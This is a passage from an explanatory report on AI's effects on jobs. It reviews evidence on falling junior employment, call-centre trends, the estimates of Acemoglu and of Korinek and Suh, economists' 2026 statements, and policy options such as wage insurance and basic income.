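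These checks make it unlikely that a general slowdown explains the whole pattern, but they don't exclude every alternative. For example, higher interest rates might lead a bank to cancel a new software project but keep its branches open. The bank would then need fewer young programmers but just as many young cashiers, and the comparison within the firm would make the difference look like an effect of AI.

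In the latest payroll figures, the decline grew from about 6% in July 2025 to about 11% in June 2026, while AI improved quickly. If high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom were the main causes, the decline should have slowed or reversed, because the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and the boom was long over by 2025. AI is therefore a more plausible cause than it was when the study first came out, though the effects of interest rates can take a long time to fade.

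The Danish study offers the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, at least in the early years. In the exposed occupations it covers, the share of early-career workers fell from about 8% by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the estimates rule out that adoption lowered the share at those workplaces by more than a third of a point. Multiplying that limit by 43% gives at most 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the overall decline.

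That limit applies only to effects that differ between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them anyway, so the comparison group was also exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some firms may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. In that case, AI would still have reduced young people's employment, but through managers' expectations rather than the software's own effects. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

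The fall in junior employment is much better established than its cause. Chatbots probably explain only a small part of the fall before 2025. The evidence that AI contributed is stronger for the period since then, but it comes mainly from US payroll data, and nobody has yet repeated the Danish comparison with more recent figures.

### Adoption and call centres in 2026

Businesses now use AI much more than they did when most of these studies collected their data. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The September 2023 figure of 3.7% covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so the two figures may not be fully comparable, but the increase is clearly large. Workers adopted AI sooner than their employers did. The 2026 edition reports that 30% of US workers used generative AI in December 2024 and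 46% did by mid-2025.

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses because chatbots can handle many of their enquiries. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their call centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

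But in the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times's *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both claims can be true, because global employment can fall while one country gains, for instance if companies move their remaining call centre work to places where wages are lower. The Philippine figure also includes firms that do other office work for foreign clients, and it comes from an association with an interest in presenting the industry as healthy.

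Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Still, the Philippine growth is evidence against the simplest version of the offshoring argument, that poorer countries lose customer service work as soon as rich countries automate it.

### What the studies leave out

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report list gaps in this evidence. The most important is that many studies have no data on use, so they measure exposure instead. The two differ greatly. In the Danish survey of 2023–24, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers which of their tasks ChatGPT could do in half the time. Even for those tasks, only about 23% of workers planned to use it in the next two weeks. Many said they needed training or that their employer restricted its use.

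If exposed workers often don't use AI, a study based on exposure may miss a real effect by mixing users with non-users, or may attribute to AI a problem that exposed occupations share for some other reason. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures use directly by surveying people in the US about the work they do with these tools.

Good data are especially scarce outside the United States. Denmark and Britain are rich too, and Denmark's linked records are unusual even among rich countries. The 2026 edition estimates that the share of working-age people who use AI ranges from over 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries. These estimates come largely from data on Microsoft Windows users, and they do not measure what has happened to people's jobs.

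There is also little research on the jobs AI creates. The Danish survey counted new tasks within existing jobs, and the freelance study counted advertisements for AI-related work, but neither shows how many people have jobs that would not exist without AI. A study that counts only the losses in exposed occupations will make the overall effect look worse than it is. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that most research has focused on employers' demand for labour and neglected other ways AI could affect workers. It also cautions that current data provide only weak evidence about the future.

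Evidence on retraining is mixed. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell et al., 2016) evaluated US government programmes and found that personal help from staff raised people's earnings, but that access to funded training brought no further gain within 15 months. That is a short period for judging training, since participants spend part of it in class instead of at work. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman et al., 2025) found that training substantially raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, although the gains were 25% smaller than for workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for jobs that make heavy use of AI gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

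## How economists disagree about the size of the risk and what to do

Economists have said little in public about the labour section of the International AI Safety Report. Most have addressed the underlying question of how much human work AI will take over, and how soon. Daron Acemoglu, who advised on the report, has published one of the lowest estimates. Anton Korinek, who reviewed the 2026 edition, co-wrote a paper in which wages could collapse within a few years.

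### Acemoglu's low estimate

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the economy-wide gain roughly equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

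*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the calculation. Acemoglu starts with an estimate that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. In workplace experiments, AI made labour about 30% more productive. Labour is about half of costs, so the overall saving is about 15%:

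0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

With unrounded figures, Acemoglu gets at most 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. For comparison, US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

Many people can lose their jobs even when productivity rises only slightly. If software replaces a call centre worker at almost the same cost, productivity barely rises, but the worker still needs a new job, and customers save too little to create much work elsewhere. The 4.6% figure is more relevant to employment, and it is low because Acemoglu expects AI to take over few tasks.

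One of the essay's objections is that Acemoglu took estimates based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and assumed they would hold for ten years. This objection has become stronger, because the share of freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index that the best agent could automate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly a year. The 23% figure is also doubtful, because it comes from the study of computer vision, not general-purpose AI. The same formula would give a gain of 15% if half of all tasks were exposed, firms could profitably automate 60% of those, and AI halved the cost. That is only a rough guide, since the theorem works best for small changes.

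The essay's main objection is that Acemoglu dismisses several other ways AI could raise productivity. AI could improve work that machines already do, such as detecting credit card fraud, speed up science, or create new tasks for people. Acemoglu argues that generative AI affects different tasks from those earlier digital technology automated, and that large scientific advances are unlikely to matter within ten years. He also argues that new tasks may be harmful, such as producing manipulative advertising. He estimates that harmful tasks could add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. On useful new tasks for people, he told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet".

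Someone who rejects Acemoglu's productivity estimate as too low on either of these grounds could be more or less worried about jobs than he is. More capable AI would put more workers at risk than he assumed, while new tasks would give displaced workers other work.

Acemoglu has since become more concerned. In July 2026 he told *AI & Tech Brief*, a Washington Post newsletter, that the progress of AI agents had surprised him (Guggenheim, 2026). He now thinks AI will "definitely" be able to do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be "huge". His quoted words are about what AI can do, which is closer to exposure than to displacement, though Guggenheim presents them as a forecast that 10% of jobs will be displaced. With the same 15% saving, automating 10% of tasks would still raise productivity by only 1.5% over the decade.

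### Korinek and Suh's high estimate

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do everything people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, for example by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below a complexity limit that rises as technology improves.

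In this model, automation has two opposing effects on wages. Every product needs a mixture of tasks, so when machines do some of them cheaply, the rest become bottlenecks and the people who do them become more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in more machines helps workers because the machines need more human work alongside them. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast capital accumulates.

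With the paper's value for how easily one task can replace another, output is

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L],

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The formula holds until Φ reaches K/(K + L). After that, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks, so some compete directly with machines and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

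The table applies these equations to the paper's starting values, then again with twice as much capital. It sets the wage at 100 when machines can do 60% of tasks, which is close to where the simulations begin.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with the original capital | Wage with twice the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82 | 90 |
| 60% | 100 | 143 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 118 |
| 90% | 35 | 37 |
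| 100% | 35 | 35 |

If automation rises from 60% to 80% of tasks while the amount of capital stays the same, wages fall by more than half. If capital doubles over the same period, wages rise by 18%. At 90% automation, even doubling capital barely protects wages. Total output holds steady or rises as wages fall, and the gains go to the owners of capital.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow steadily. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

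The results depend most on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there are always harder tasks that machines cannot yet do, wages can keep growing under the paper's parameters as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year.

What happens to wages also depends on other assumptions. If AI also automates research, faster technological progress could make wages rise again after a collapse. But if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even in the business-as-usual scenario. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top could earn more and more while everyone else's wages collapse.

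One objection is that people may prefer humans to do some jobs. Korinek and Suh accept that society might reserve jobs such as priest and judge for humans, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. But they doubt that all of them would last. Keeping human judges would be hard to justify, for example, if AI judges proved much fairer.

They also respond to the hope that AI will create new kinds of work. Writing prompts for chatbots was a new job, but it combines old activities such as deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough. An AI that could already do these could do the new job as soon as it appeared. The argument is convincing if AI can do every basic task as cheaply as a person. Until then, people can still find work in new jobs, doing the parts that machines do badly.

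### Where the two papers differ

The economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will be able to do and how soon. Acemoglu's forecast of 4.6% of tasks over ten years is about half a percentage point a year. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages rise throughout. The papers define tasks differently, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but Acemoglu's forecast clearly belongs with the mildest scenario. Korinek and Suh don't say how likely the other scenarios are.

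Recent progress makes Acemoglu's original inputs look too low, but it does not show that AI will soon do nearly everything, which the wage collapse scenario requires. AI could automate much more than 4.6% of tasks while wages still rise on average.

### Where opinion stood in 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement that begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories warn that the resulting economic transformation could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and much higher living standards among the possible gains. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects now and to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

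Korinek organised the statement with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, and Cunningham works at METR. The signatories included Acemoglu and 15 other Nobel laureates. Associated Press (2026) reported that Bengio had also signed, and Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had too. Axios (2026) reported almost 2,000 signatories within two days, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right.

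The statement is evidence that economists take the possibility seriously, but not that they agree on a forecast. Its predictions all use "may" or "could", so Acemoglu and Korinek could both sign without settling their disagreement. It also proposes no particular policy. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed but told Guggenheim that it was "too weak" because it set out no principle for governments to follow. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine.

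Surveys suggest that most economists expected smaller effects than the statement warns of. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 economists, in which eight expected no net change in jobs, five losses and three growth. The second survey is tiny, and both came before the large gains in agents' abilities that autumn.

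Anthropic's leaders have made very different statements about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his evidence that US unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

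Both statements could turn out to be right, because Amodei's five years run until 2030, but the fastest version of his forecast has already failed. McCrory's comparison also leaves out graduates who have never worked, because US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. These graduates are among the people most affected if firms stop hiring juniors, as the payroll study suggests they have.

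Amodei's position has shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill the worker's time. But for everyone to keep their job, customers would have to buy ten times as much. If labour is the only cost and the product's price elasticity of demand is 0.5, only 32 of 100 workers would remain. In June he returned to warning of lasting job losses. Both men work for a company that sells the technology. It could benefit from dramatic forecasts, which can make its products seem more valuable, or from reassuring ones, which can reduce pressure for regulation.

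In October the IMF warned that AI could reduce entry-level opportunities for graduates even while investment in AI supports growth. *Graduates Face AI Job Crisis* (Puri, 2026) reports that the IMF estimated AI could affect 40% of jobs worldwide. That matches the IMF's 2024 exposure estimate, so it is not new evidence of job losses. The concern about graduates is better supported, since it fits the studies that found fewer junior jobs.

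### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may adopt policies that prove useless or harmful, but those that wait for strong evidence may be too late to protect people. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, also warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to use. Economic implications are one of that report's seven subjects.

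Acting early on jobs has clear risks. A government that paid to retrain thousands of clerks as programmers in 2022 would have sent them into an occupation where junior hiring was about to fall. Policies can also be hard to reverse. If a government taxed automation to protect jobs and the threat turned out to be small, the protected industries would still lobby to keep the tax.

But evidence about jobs arrives slowly. The Danish data, for example, end before agents were in wide use. By the time researchers can measure the effect of today's agents on careers, many of the people affected will already have lost years of experience, and job loss can reduce a person's earnings for 20 years. This is a reason to favour policies that are cheap to start, easy to reverse or designed to expand only if conditions get worse.

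### What governments could do

Better monitoring is the easiest step to justify. It makes every other response easier to target, though it protects nobody by itself. Brynjolfsson's dashboard, built with ADP, tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in near-real time. Governments could combine such data with records of which firms use AI and for what. They would need to be careful with measures of exposure to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five such measures and found that they differed most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

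Income support can help without anyone having to predict which jobs will disappear. Amodei has called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. If someone went from earning $50,000 to $40,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, they would receive $5,000 a year. Wage insurance helps people who find new jobs that pay less, but it does little for graduates who have never had a job, or for anyone if wages collapse everywhere.

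A basic income would cover those people but cost much more. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million US adults would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, a large commitment to make before the harm has appeared. It would be more affordable in Korinek and Suh's collapse scenarios because output grows rapidly, but governments would have to fund it by taxing capital, since wages would provide little revenue.

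Support could instead expand automatically as conditions worsen. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework with three levels of response tied to the unemployment rate, according to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026). This partly avoids the evidence dilemma, because governments can agree the rules now and spend the money only if it is needed. However, the fall in junior employment has barely affected the overall figures, so it might not trigger any extra support. Using the youth employment rate as the trigger would detect that problem sooner.

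Retraining is most useful if AI eliminates some occupations while others grow. The evidence on past programmes is mixed, and it is hard to predict which skills will still be in demand when a course ends. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* recommends targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. This makes sense if the effects stay uneven, but if AI eventually does nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, retraining can only delay the loss of work.

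Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson want companies to build AI that augments workers instead of replacing them. Acemoglu argues that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". A government could, for example, fund tools that help nurses diagnose more conditions, or stop taxing wages more heavily than software. If such policies worked, they would prevent harm that income support can only compensate for.

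The same model can do both, and the 2026 edition notes that it is often hard to predict which will happen before a system is in use. Incentives for employers are therefore a more practical way to steer the outcome than rules about which models companies may build.

Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, this would keep wages growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually lose almost everything it could have produced. A temporary slowdown to give workers time to adjust is therefore much easier to defend than a permanent limit.
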